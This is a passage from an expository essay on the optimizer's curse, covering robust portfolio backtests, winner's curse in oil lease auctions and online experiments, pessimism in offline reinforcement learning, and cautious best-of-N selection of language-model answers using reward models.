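Robust portfolios did better than plug-in portfolios in *Robust MCVaR Portfolio Optimization with Ellipsoidal Support* (Yadav and Mehra, 2025). The plug-in investor minimises her average loss in the worst few percent of weeks while aiming for a minimum return. The robust investor does the same, but assumes that every recorded week could have gone worse, by an amount that is larger when her portfolio is more concentrated. In the worst case, each week's return is 4.2 percentage points lower if she splits her money evenly over three shares, and 2.4 points lower if she splits it evenly over nine. She also requires her portfolio to meet the return target with high probability under every distribution near the observed one.

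Yadav and Mehra tested robust and plug-in portfolios on shares from six markets between 2012 and 2024. In each of 144 windows, they fitted the portfolios to 50 weeks of data and held them for the next four weeks. The robust portfolios earned more on average than the plug-in portfolios in all six markets. Among the largest American companies, for example, a robust portfolio of nine shares earned about 0.30% a week and the plug-in portfolio 0.17%. An equally weighted portfolio earned 0.28%, more than the robust portfolios of any other size they tried in that market.

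The plug-in investor in this comparison was trying to reduce her losses, not maximise her average return, so average returns do not show whether the robust investor did better at that aim. The robust portfolios of American shares had smaller losses at four of the five portfolio sizes, but with nine shares the average loss in the worst 5% of windows was only slightly smaller, at 2.3% instead of 2.4%. The data include only companies that were still in their index in September 2024. An investor in 2012 could not have known which companies would survive, and leaving out the failures may improve the results of some rules more than others.

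*Sparsity Regularized and Robust Mean Variance Portfolio Selection Under Ellipsoidal Uncertainty* (Akkaya, Yayla and colleagues, 2026) is the study with 215 rebalancing dates. The investor uses the previous 252 trading days to choose among 100 groups of American shares, then holds the portfolio for 21 days. She aims for a return slightly above the risk-free rate with as little variance as possible, and the model penalises each asset she holds to keep the number small. The robust version must reach the target return for every set of average returns in an ellipsoid. The table compares the robust and plug-in versions at each combination of penalty and ellipsoid radius.

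| Penalty per asset | Radius | Yearly Sharpe ratio, plug-in | Yearly Sharpe ratio, robust | Assets held, plug-in | Assets held, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Higher | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Lower | 0.10 | 0.431 | 0.431 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Lower | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The robust portfolios also earned higher average returns, up to 0.29% a year above the safe rate against about 0.01%. Akkaya and colleagues nonetheless decline to claim that the robust model is better in general, and their own formula gives a further reason for care. For a given choice of assets, the robust portfolio is the plug-in portfolio multiplied by

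$$\frac{H}{H-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the radius and $H$ is the highest Sharpe ratio that those assets appear to offer. This multiplier is greater than one. An investor who must reach a fixed target in the worst case has to stake more, whereas the investor with a single asset responded to the same fear by staking less. Larger stakes raise her average return whenever the assets do well. They also make variance more important relative to the penalty per asset, so she spreads her money over about three assets instead of one. The higher Sharpe ratios may come from that extra diversification, which she could have had without an uncertainty set by lowering the penalty. A comparison at equal numbers of assets would separate the two explanations.

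### One history and many explanations

The backtest covers a single history of 215 holding periods, or about 18 years. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over 18 years has a standard error of about 0.24, and the largest gap in the table is 0.16. Because both portfolios faced the same markets, they share some of their luck, and the gap may be more reliable than either figure alone, but it is still small.

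Average returns are just as hard to compare. If a robust portfolio truly earns 1 percentage point a year more than a plug-in portfolio, and the difference between their yearly returns has a standard deviation of 5 points, it takes 100 years for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Testing on more indexes helps less than it seems to, because most of the shares in the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ-100 are also in the Russell 1000, and the backtest by Wang and colleagues covers the same two years for every index. A radius chosen with hindsight can inflate the robust portfolio's measured advantage further, as it can in simulations.

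For this reason Cornuéjols, Elçi and Patil, in *Addressing Estimation Errors on Expected Asset Returns through Robust Portfolio Optimization*, consider it infeasible to get statistically significant results from real returns. They calculated the averages and correlations of real sector and industry returns, treated these as the truth, and drew 10,000 artificial 24-month histories from them. The next table shows the share of the gap between the plug-in portfolio and the best possible one that their robust portfolios closed, averaged over five datasets. A negative number means the robust portfolio earned less than the plug-in one.

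| Robust penalty | Low risk limit | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier on volatile assets | 0.5% | −1.7% | −4.6% | −7.1% |
| Equal for all assets | 2.8% | 2.7% | 1.0% | −1.0% |
| Lighter on volatile assets | 3.5% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The method in the top row penalises volatile assets more, because their average returns are harder to measure, and it did worst. The best result came from the bottom row, which penalises the best-measured assets most. In these data, volatile assets tended to have higher true returns, as investors would demand in exchange for the risk, so a penalty based on noise steered money away from better assets. The commuter had the same problem when the service she had timed less often was the better one.

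Even the best penalty had a small effect on the average return. In one example at the medium risk limit, it rose from 1.030% to 1.035% a month, while its standard deviation across samples fell by about a quarter. Cornuéjols and colleagues also chose the penalty's weight with hindsight.

Another of their experiments shows why noise and change are hard to tell apart in a backtest. They let the true average returns drift, following a moving average of the real record. If noise were the only problem, more data would always help. But for monthly returns on 11 sectors, the best length of record was about 24 months, and longer records gave worse portfolios because the old returns were out of date. A robust rule may therefore win a backtest by guarding against change. In the study by Yadav and Mehra, the robust portfolio's clearest advantage came between October 2007 and February 2009, when the American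 market collapsed. The robust portfolio of three shares lost about half as much as the plug-in portfolio in that period, but the two were about equal in calm and rising markets. This suggests that the robust portfolio's advantage came at least as much from protection against a changing market as from a correction for noise.

### Bidding for oil leases

In an auction, the optimizer's curse costs bidders money. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described this in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971). Oil companies had been submitting sealed bids for the right to drill in the Gulf of Mexico. The region held plenty of oil and gas, yet the engineers reported that since 1950 the industry had earned less on its leases there than it could have at a local credit union.

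Suppose a lease is worth 10 million dollars to any company that wins it. Four companies make unbiased estimates of its value, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 million. If each company bids its estimate, the highest bidder wins and pays 13.1 million on average. With ten companies, the average winning bid is 14.6 million. Economists call this overpayment the winner's curse.

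The remedy, known as bid shading, is to bid less than the estimate. To break even on average, four bidders must all subtract 3.1 million from their estimates, and ten must all subtract 4.6 million. Capen and his colleagues advised companies to bid lower when they faced more rivals, and also when they knew less than their rivals, because a poorly informed company wins mainly when it has greatly overestimated the lease's value.

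If all the bidders shade their bids by the same amount, the same oil company wins, but it gains because its estimate determines what it pays. Correcting an overestimate is therefore enough to improve the decision in an auction, even if the ranking of options stays the same, whereas the commuter would have gained nothing by lowering both her estimates equally.

Capen and his colleagues also reported that in a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled 900 million dollars and the second-highest bids 370 million. Gaps this large show that the companies' estimates varied widely, but some winners may have had better information or a better use for the land. The Gulf record is stronger evidence of overpayment because it compares bids with what the leases later earned. Neither record compares the profits of companies that shaded their bids with those of companies that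 did not, so the case for shading depends on the mathematics.

### Winning experiments

Internet companies test product changes by showing the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. They usually launch a change if its estimated effect is positive and statistically significant. In *Winner's Curse* (2018), Minyong Lee and Milan Shen described how this selection at the travel company Airbnb makes the sum of the launched changes' estimated effects overstate their total effect. They derived a correction that improves the company's accounts of what its experiments have achieved but does not alter which changes it launches.

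Suppose the true effects of a company's ideas are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of one experiment. The company launches every change whose estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The estimates for the launched changes average 2.6 standard errors, while their true effects average 1.3, so the estimates overstate the average effect by a factor of two.

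The significance test is a lower-confidence-bound rule, since it subtracts about two standard errors before comparing a new version with the old one. The next table gives the average gain per experiment, in standard errors, when launching costs nothing.

| Launch if the estimate is above | Average idea has no effect | Average idea does harm of one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plug-in) | 0.28 | −0.02 |
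| 1 standard error | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If good and bad ideas are equally common, the company loses more than half of its possible gain by requiring statistical significance, even though the winning estimates are double the true values. If most ideas are harmful, it needs some caution, but the usual threshold is still too strict in this example.

A company with a long record of experiments can learn which case it is in. In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (2019), Dominic Coey and Tom Cunningham randomly split the users in each of 226 Facebook News Feed experiments into halves and learned how best to predict the result in one half from the results in the other. The predictions shrank the estimates by an amount that could also depend on other measurements from the same experiment. The predictions' average squared error was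 44% lower than that of the raw estimates and 18% lower than that of James–Stein shrinkage. Coey and Cunningham concluded that using the predictions would also have substantially improved the company's launch decisions.

This evidence isolates noise unusually well. Both halves of an experiment run at the same time on the same kind of users, so outside changes affect them equally and the remaining difference between them is random. Portfolio backtests lack this advantage. The result supports shrinkage learned from many similar decisions but does not test a worst-case rule.

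### Adjusting a rollout up or down

After an experiment, a company may also have to decide how to run the new version. He, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Post-Experiment Decisions*, give the example of a retailer that tries self-checkout machines in a few stores. It must then decide whether to install them everywhere and, if so, how much stock each store should hold. They propose that the company take its usual estimate of the effect and raise or lower it, by one amount for the installation decision and by another for the stock decision.

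The right direction depends on how the profit responds to the true effect. Suppose that after shrinkage the estimated effect is $m$, with a remaining standard deviation of $s$, and that a true effect of $\tau$ brings a profit of $\tau-0.1\tau^2$. The average profit is then

$$m-0.1\,(m^2+s^2).$$

If $s$ is 2, the company should install the machines only when $m$ is above about 0.42, because it loses more from an effect below expectations than it gains from one equally far above them. If the profit is $\tau+0.1\tau^2$ instead, perhaps because the company can expand when the machines work well, it should install them whenever $m$ is above about −0.42. Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation if the prior had little weight, and the two thresholds would move to about 0.1 and −0.1.

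He and colleagues prove that their two adjustments shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of stores and the sample grow together. The adjustments can also depend on each other, so a change in the rule for installing the machines may call for a larger or smaller change in the stock. In many cases the method equals or comes close to the best possible Bayesian decision. This result about better decisions comes from a model with a known prior, not from the records of companies that adopted the method. It also does not support caution as a general policy, since the best adjustment is sometimes optimistic.

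### Gains that exist only in the model

A company can measure what a product earns after launch, but researchers who propose a new way to make decisions often cannot observe its benefit, so they estimate it with a model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) reviews ten years of articles in the journal *Management Science* and identifies 55 that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. All but two calculated the improvement in a way that is subject to the winner's curse, and 35 used the same model to choose the decision and to judge it. Three allowed for uncertain parameters through robust optimisation, and two tried to remove the bias.

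Bastani and colleagues show that neither of the usual defences, that the model predicts well or that separate data were used to evaluate the decision, is enough if the model has the wrong form. Suppose a dose can be anything from 0 to 1, and the benefit rises in a straight line to 100 at a dose of 0.99, then falls to zero at a dose of 1. A researcher fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data without noise. The line fits almost perfectly, except at the highest doses. The dose with the highest predicted benefit is 1, where the prediction is 99.5 but the true benefit is zero. Fresh data would produce the same line and the same prediction. Both the bad decision and the false forecast come from a wrong model rather than estimation noise.

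Shrinkage can have a similar effect. Suppose nearly all refugees in the records went to city B, and those with more schooling found work more often. There are too few records from city A to tell whether schooling helps everywhere or only in B. A method that penalises large coefficients splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. It then predicts that people with little schooling would be more likely to find work in A than in B, even if the city makes no difference to anyone. The error is nearly the same in every large sample, so testing the method on separate parts of the data does not reveal it.

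Bastani and colleagues measured the problem in a realistic simulation of refugee placement in the United States. An agency assigns refugees to 43 locations with limited capacity and tries to maximise the number who have jobs after 90 days. A refugee's chance of a job depends on the person and on the location, but no kind of person does especially well in any particular location. Every assignment that fills all the locations therefore leads to the same expected number of jobs. The standard method's estimates nevertheless showed a gain of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee placement had estimated gains of 22% to 75% with methods of this kind.

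The false gain in this simulation is entirely overestimation. All assignments are equally good, so regret is zero, as it was for Smith and Winkler's three options of equal value. The simulation shows that no one could have told from the published studies' estimates whether the gains were real, but it does not show that they were false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee research teams produced new estimates that do not rely on a model to fill in missing outcomes. These estimates use only the refugees whose actual location matches the proposed one, and with 43 locations there are few such refugees.

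## Policies learned from logged data and answers ranked by reward models

The refugee agency had to plan new placements using records of old ones, and many hospitals, schools and websites are in the same position. A program can learn a game by trying moves in a simulator. But Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that accurate simulators of patients or customers are hard to build, and that trying poor decisions on real people can harm them. The decision-maker therefore has to use a fixed log of past actions and results to choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning.

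Like the commuter, she chooses once and cannot test her choice first. But how precisely she can measure each option depends on how often the people who produced the log chose it. Doctors prescribe some treatments every day and others once a year, so her estimates for the rare treatments are far noisier. A policy has good coverage if the log contains many records of the actions it would take.

Good coverage is harder to get when a policy makes several decisions in a row. Suppose doctors chose at random between two treatments at each of ten visits. Only one patient in 1,024 would have received the exact sequence that a given policy prescribes. Jiang and Xie show that the data needed to evaluate a policy from whole sequences can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that keep track of the patient's condition need less data, because they can combine records from patients in the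 same condition.

### Why plug-in learning drifts to rare actions

Suppose a clinic's usual treatment has an average outcome of 0.5 and a rival treatment has an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 between patients. The log covers $n$ patients who had the usual treatment and one who had the rival. Under the plug-in rule, the clinic switches if that one patient did better than the average of the others, which happens about 31% of the time. Its average regret is 0.15 whether $n$ is a hundred or a million, because more records of the usual treatment do not make the rival's estimate less noisy.

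The clinic's regret goes to zero under the lower-confidence-bound rule if the number of standard errors the rule subtracts grows slowly with the number of logged records, $n$, for example as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. With 100 records of the usual treatment, the rule subtracts about 3 standard errors from each estimate, and the clinic's average regret is 0.0003. With 10,000, it subtracts 4.3, and the regret is below one in a million. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets*, also point out that plug-in methods can do badly even with two actions. Lam's large-sample theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies when more data reduce the noise in the whole decision.

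Having many rare actions makes the problem worse, as a longer list of worthless options did. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the cause "spurious correlation", which is another name for the optimizer's curse.

Estimation noise causes the clinic's problem, since its patients and treatments have not changed and more records of the rival treatment would solve it. Some writers on offline learning, however, describe the mismatch between the logged actions and the chosen ones as distribution shift.

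### One good policy is enough

A short proof shows what the log has to contain. Suppose every action's true value $v_i$ lies within a margin $w_i$ of its estimate $\hat v_i$, and let $c$ be the action with the highest lower bound $\hat v_i - w_i$. Then for any action $i$,

$$v_i - v_c \;\le\; v_i - (\hat v_c - w_c) \;\le\; v_i - (\hat v_i - w_i) \;\le\; 2w_i.$$

The first inequality holds because the chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because that lower bound is the highest. The third holds because $v_i$ is at most $\hat v_i + w_i$. If $i$ is the best action, the regret is at most twice the margin on that action alone. If the log contains few records of the best action but many of one almost as good, the decision-maker can apply the inequality to the second action. Her regret is then at most the difference in value between the two actions plus twice the second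 action's margin, and both of these are small.

Under the plug-in rule, the same reasoning bounds the regret only by the sum of the margins on the best action and the chosen action. The second margin can be huge, because actions that are rare in the logged data have wide margins and the rule tends to choose them. A guarantee for the plug-in rule therefore needs good coverage of every action it might choose by mistake. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard the pessimistic inequality as folklore and note that it holds for data-driven optimisation problems of any structure.

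Jin and colleagues extend the result to sequences of decisions. The learner works backwards from the last step. In each situation, she estimates each action's immediate payoff plus the value of what follows, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and picks the action with the highest result. She uses these reduced values to evaluate the step before. If the penalties are large enough to cover all the estimation errors at once, her regret is at most twice the total penalty along the path that the best policy would follow, regardless of the penalties on other paths.

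Most earlier guarantees required the log to cover all policies, but Jin and colleagues require it to cover only the best one. They prove that, under this condition, regret falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded sequences when payoffs and transitions are linear in known features. They also prove that no method can have a much better worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

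Applying a penalty of this kind again amounts to taking the worst case over an uncertainty set, and the guarantee depends on the set's shape. Li and colleagues compare sets for payoffs that are linear in $d$ features. To contain the true coefficients reliably, a ball needs a radius that grows with $\sqrt d$, while a box needs a half-width that hardly grows with $d$. If the best policy's value depends on only one of 100 equally well-measured features, the upper bound on regret is about ten times as high with the ball as with the box. Apart from logarithmic factors, the box's guarantee is never worse than the ball's. In the investor's problem, an ellipsoid was less cautious than a box, but both had the same radius there, whereas here each set is just large enough to contain the true coefficients.

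### When pessimism, neutrality and optimism win

These guarantees do not show that pessimism is the best rule for every log. Xiao and colleagues study all the rules that rank actions by

$$\hat v_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the log shows action $i$. A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the plug-in rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty. They prove that all three kinds are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, as long as $\alpha$ is not too large in either direction. In other words, each rule's regret on its own worst problem is close to the lowest that any rule could guarantee.

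The clinic's choice shows why the worst case doesn't distinguish them. The next table gives average regret when the clinic has a great many records of the usual treatment, whose value is 0.5, and one record of the rival.

| Rule | Rival worth 0 | Rival worth 1 | Both equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two standard errors | 0.47 | 0.003 | 0.23 |
| Plug-in | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Subtract two standard errors | 0.003 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

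Pessimism and optimism are mirror images, and each does badly on some problem. The plug-in rule's worst-case regret is about a third of theirs, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between the three because it holds only up to constant factors. The theorem is also uninformative when the log has poor coverage. Its payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 1 under any rule. With 100 actions, the theorem's limit on regret falls below 1 only if the log contains every action at least about 770 times.

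Xiao and colleagues therefore derive separate limits that depend on which actions the log covers:

- The pessimistic rule does well if the log has many records of at least one good action.
- The optimistic rule does well if there is a good action such that the log has many records of everything worse.
- The plug-in rule has a good guarantee only if the log has many records both of a good action and of everything worse.

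They tested the first two conditions in simulations with 100 actions whose true values were evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret when 30% of the logged records were of the best action, or of the tenth best, and the rest were spread evenly over the other actions. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when the log contained very few records of the best action, or of the ten best, and many of the others.

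With only two actions, neither pessimism nor optimism has an advantage overall. Xiao and colleagues gave one action more records than the other (10 against 5, then 100 against 10) and varied the difference between their true values from −1 to 1. Pessimism was best when the better action had more records, which was half of the cases, and optimism was best in the other half.

Pessimism is more likely to be the best rule when there are more actions. Suppose there are ten actions and the log covers a random five of them well. The optimistic rule has the better guarantee only if those five are the five worst, which is one of 252 possible sets. Xiao and colleagues ran simulations that chose the well-covered actions at random. As they added actions, the share of problems on which pessimism beat both other rules quickly approached 100%.

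Actions in real logs are not chosen at random, which may help or hurt pessimism. Doctors prescribe treatments they expect to work, so a medical log is likely to cover at least one good treatment. But pessimism works poorly when the log covers mostly bad actions. The learner then picks the best of the bad ones, because it has too few records of any better action to estimate its value reliably.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can come close to the best achievable regret on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which another minimax-optimal rule has far lower regret, and the ratio between the two regrets has no upper limit. Both regrets can still be negligible. In the pair of problems they use for the proof, with 100 records of each action, even the higher regret is less than one part in a billion.

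To find a standard that separates the rules, they divide the regret on each problem by the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best action's value if told which action it was. By this criterion, the pessimistic rule's worst ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, while the ratios for the plug-in and optimistic rules can grow faster without limit. The criterion is reasonable for someone who wants low regret whenever the log contains good information about the best action. But it gives little weight to large losses when the log has hardly any records of that action, which is where pessimism does worst, so the result doesn't show that everyone should adopt the pessimistic rule.

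### Picking the best of many answers

A similar problem arises when a program has to select one of several answers that a language model has generated for a prompt. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model, a second model trained to predict the quality of an answer, scores $N$ candidates, and the program returns the one with the highest score. This is the plug-in rule with scores as estimates. A larger $N$ makes it more likely that the candidates include a very good answer, but also that they include a bad answer with a score that is far too high.

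If all the scores were equally noisy, with normal errors, the top answer would still be the best choice, as it was for the commuter who had timed both services equally often, and increasing the number of candidates, $N$, could only help. But in experiments, accuracy often rises with $N$ at first and later falls. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall to scoring errors on answers that the language model rarely gives. A larger $N$ brings in more of these answers.

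Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score of 1, no other answer scores as high, and all the other scores are correct. The mean squared error is then 0.0001. Best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. A reward model can therefore score typical answers accurately and still fail badly when it is used to pick the highest-scoring answer from a large set.

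Huang and colleagues prove a limit that combines both effects. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's usual answers. Let $C$ measure coverage, with higher values meaning worse coverage. If the language model is right 5% of the time and the ideal policy picks evenly among its correct answers, $C$ is 1/0.05 = 20. With true quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

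$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, and the second rises because they include more overrated ones. For $C=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the sum is lowest when $N$ is about 250. Huang and colleagues construct problems on which regret does grow in proportion to $\sqrt N$, apart from logarithmic factors.

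### A limit on how often a rare answer can win

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, uses the scores without always returning the top answer:

1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find a threshold such that the average amount by which scores exceed it, counting lower scores as zero, equals a chosen number $\beta$.
3. Accept each answer with a probability proportional to its excess over the threshold, and return the first one accepted.

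Suppose four answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\beta=0.25$, the threshold is 0.43, and the program returns the first three answers with probabilities of about 57%, 37% and 7%. With $\beta=0.05$, the threshold is 0.8, so it always returns the top answer, as best-of-4 would.

The method approximately maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the chi-square divergence from the language model's usual answers. Duchi and Namkoong used the same divergence to define their reweighted set. The divergence penalty limits how much more often than usual a rare answer can appear. With $\beta=0.1$ and enough candidates, the program returns the overrated answer from the last example at most about 0.1% of the time, and drawing more candidates does not raise this limit.

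With the right $\beta$, the pessimistic method's regret bound is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method's guarantee can be better by more than a constant factor. With the best $N$, the bound for best-of-N shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 1,000 for the pessimistic method and about 100 for best-of-N. Finding the right $\beta$ requires knowing both $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers usually don't know. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $N$, but accuracy can still fall as $N$ grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

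Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU), and competition mathematics (MATH). The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from 2024. The rows list four reward models in order of size.

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
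|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | −5.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 5.6 | 4.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 18.4 | 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.0 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 41.5 | 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points for MMLU and MATH. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N was worse than taking a single answer. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case but fixed $N$ at 8,192 for best-of-N. A developer who noticed accuracy falling could have chosen a smaller $N$. These models are far behind current ones, so the results are evidence about how selection goes wrong, not about what language models can do today.

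### A penalty for unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider inference-time pessimism too conservative because it holds back all unusual answers alike, including good ones. They also observe that it rarely beats best-of-$N$ with the best choice of $N$. Their method, caution, subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest result, much like the lower-confidence-bound rule.

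When a reward model's score has no standard error, a penalty on the score can instead be based on how unfamiliar the answer is. One method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network predicts well for answers like those it was trained on and badly for unusual ones, so its prediction error can serve as the penalty. More accurate networks did not give better results, probably because they also predicted well for unusual answers.

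Yu and colleagues tested the method with the OASST reward model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model from 2024. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K problems, then also applied it to 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and to a set of varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Score alone, best $N$ | Score alone, $N=512$ | Score minus penalty, $N=512$ | Penalty alone, $N=512$ |
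|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalised score was more accurate than best-of-N even at the best $N$, a stricter comparison than the one Huang and colleagues made. Accuracy stayed at about 80% or 81% when the penalty made up anything from 60% to 100% of the combined score, so the result did not depend on careful tuning. On the other two tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward score and returned the most familiar answer. The reward score was so unreliable on these tests that a rule with no estimate of quality beat it, just as equal weights beat many optimised portfolios.

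But reward-model error is partly systematic, so this is not a clean test of correcting for noise. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. A bias towards long answers does not average out over many prompts, and training the reward model on more data with the same bias would not remove it. It is more like the error from the badly fitting straight line in Bastani and colleagues' dosing example than the commuter's random timing errors.

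Part of the gain may also come from penalising answers in the wrong format. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format, which the short answer followed and the long one did not. Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the long answer was penalised. Discarding every answer in the wrong format might have achieved some of the same improvement without estimating uncertainty.

### When many answers score near the top

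Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the distribution of scores for each prompt. They use "optimism" for rules that strongly favour the highest scores, including best-of-N, whereas Xiao and colleagues' optimistic rule adds a bonus for uncertainty. They scale the scores so that the maximum is 1 and assume that the chance of a score within $u$ of the maximum is

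$$u^{1/\kappa}.$$

They call the tail heavy when $\kappa$ is large and many answers score near the maximum, and light when $\kappa$ is small and high scores are exponentially rare. For example, the chance of a score above 0.9 is 56% if $\kappa$ is 4 and 0.01% if $\kappa$ is 0.25. This differs from the usual statistical meaning, in which a heavy tail makes extreme values more common than a normal distribution would.

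Pessimism has been found to work better when the reward scores have a heavy tail, and optimism when the tail is light. With a heavy tail, many answers score close to the maximum, so a program that strongly favours the highest-scoring answers gains little in score and is more affected by scoring errors. With a light tail, high scores are rare, so a cautious program mostly returns mediocre answers and misses the few that stand out.

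Their theory compares upper bounds on regret, and a rule with a higher bound may still have lower regret. Their version of pessimism is also more conservative than the original. It omits Huang and colleagues' threshold, so an answer that scores 1.0 can never get more than twice the weight of one that scores 0.5, however small the penalty. An optimistic rule with exponential weights can give the higher-scoring answer 148 times the weight of the other.

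Hsu and colleagues' method, Best-of-Tails, estimates $\kappa$ for each prompt from the highest scores and moves between the two kinds of weighting. They tested it on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three small language models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, best-of-N typically became less accurate, and inference-time pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak accuracy than inference-time pessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of $\kappa$ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers.

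A developer cannot tell from the distribution of scores whether the high scores are correct. Two prompts can have the same $\kappa$ even if the top answers are excellent for one and merely long for the other, and best-of-N would then be right only for the first. To tell the two prompts apart, the developer would have to check some of the top-scoring answers by another method.
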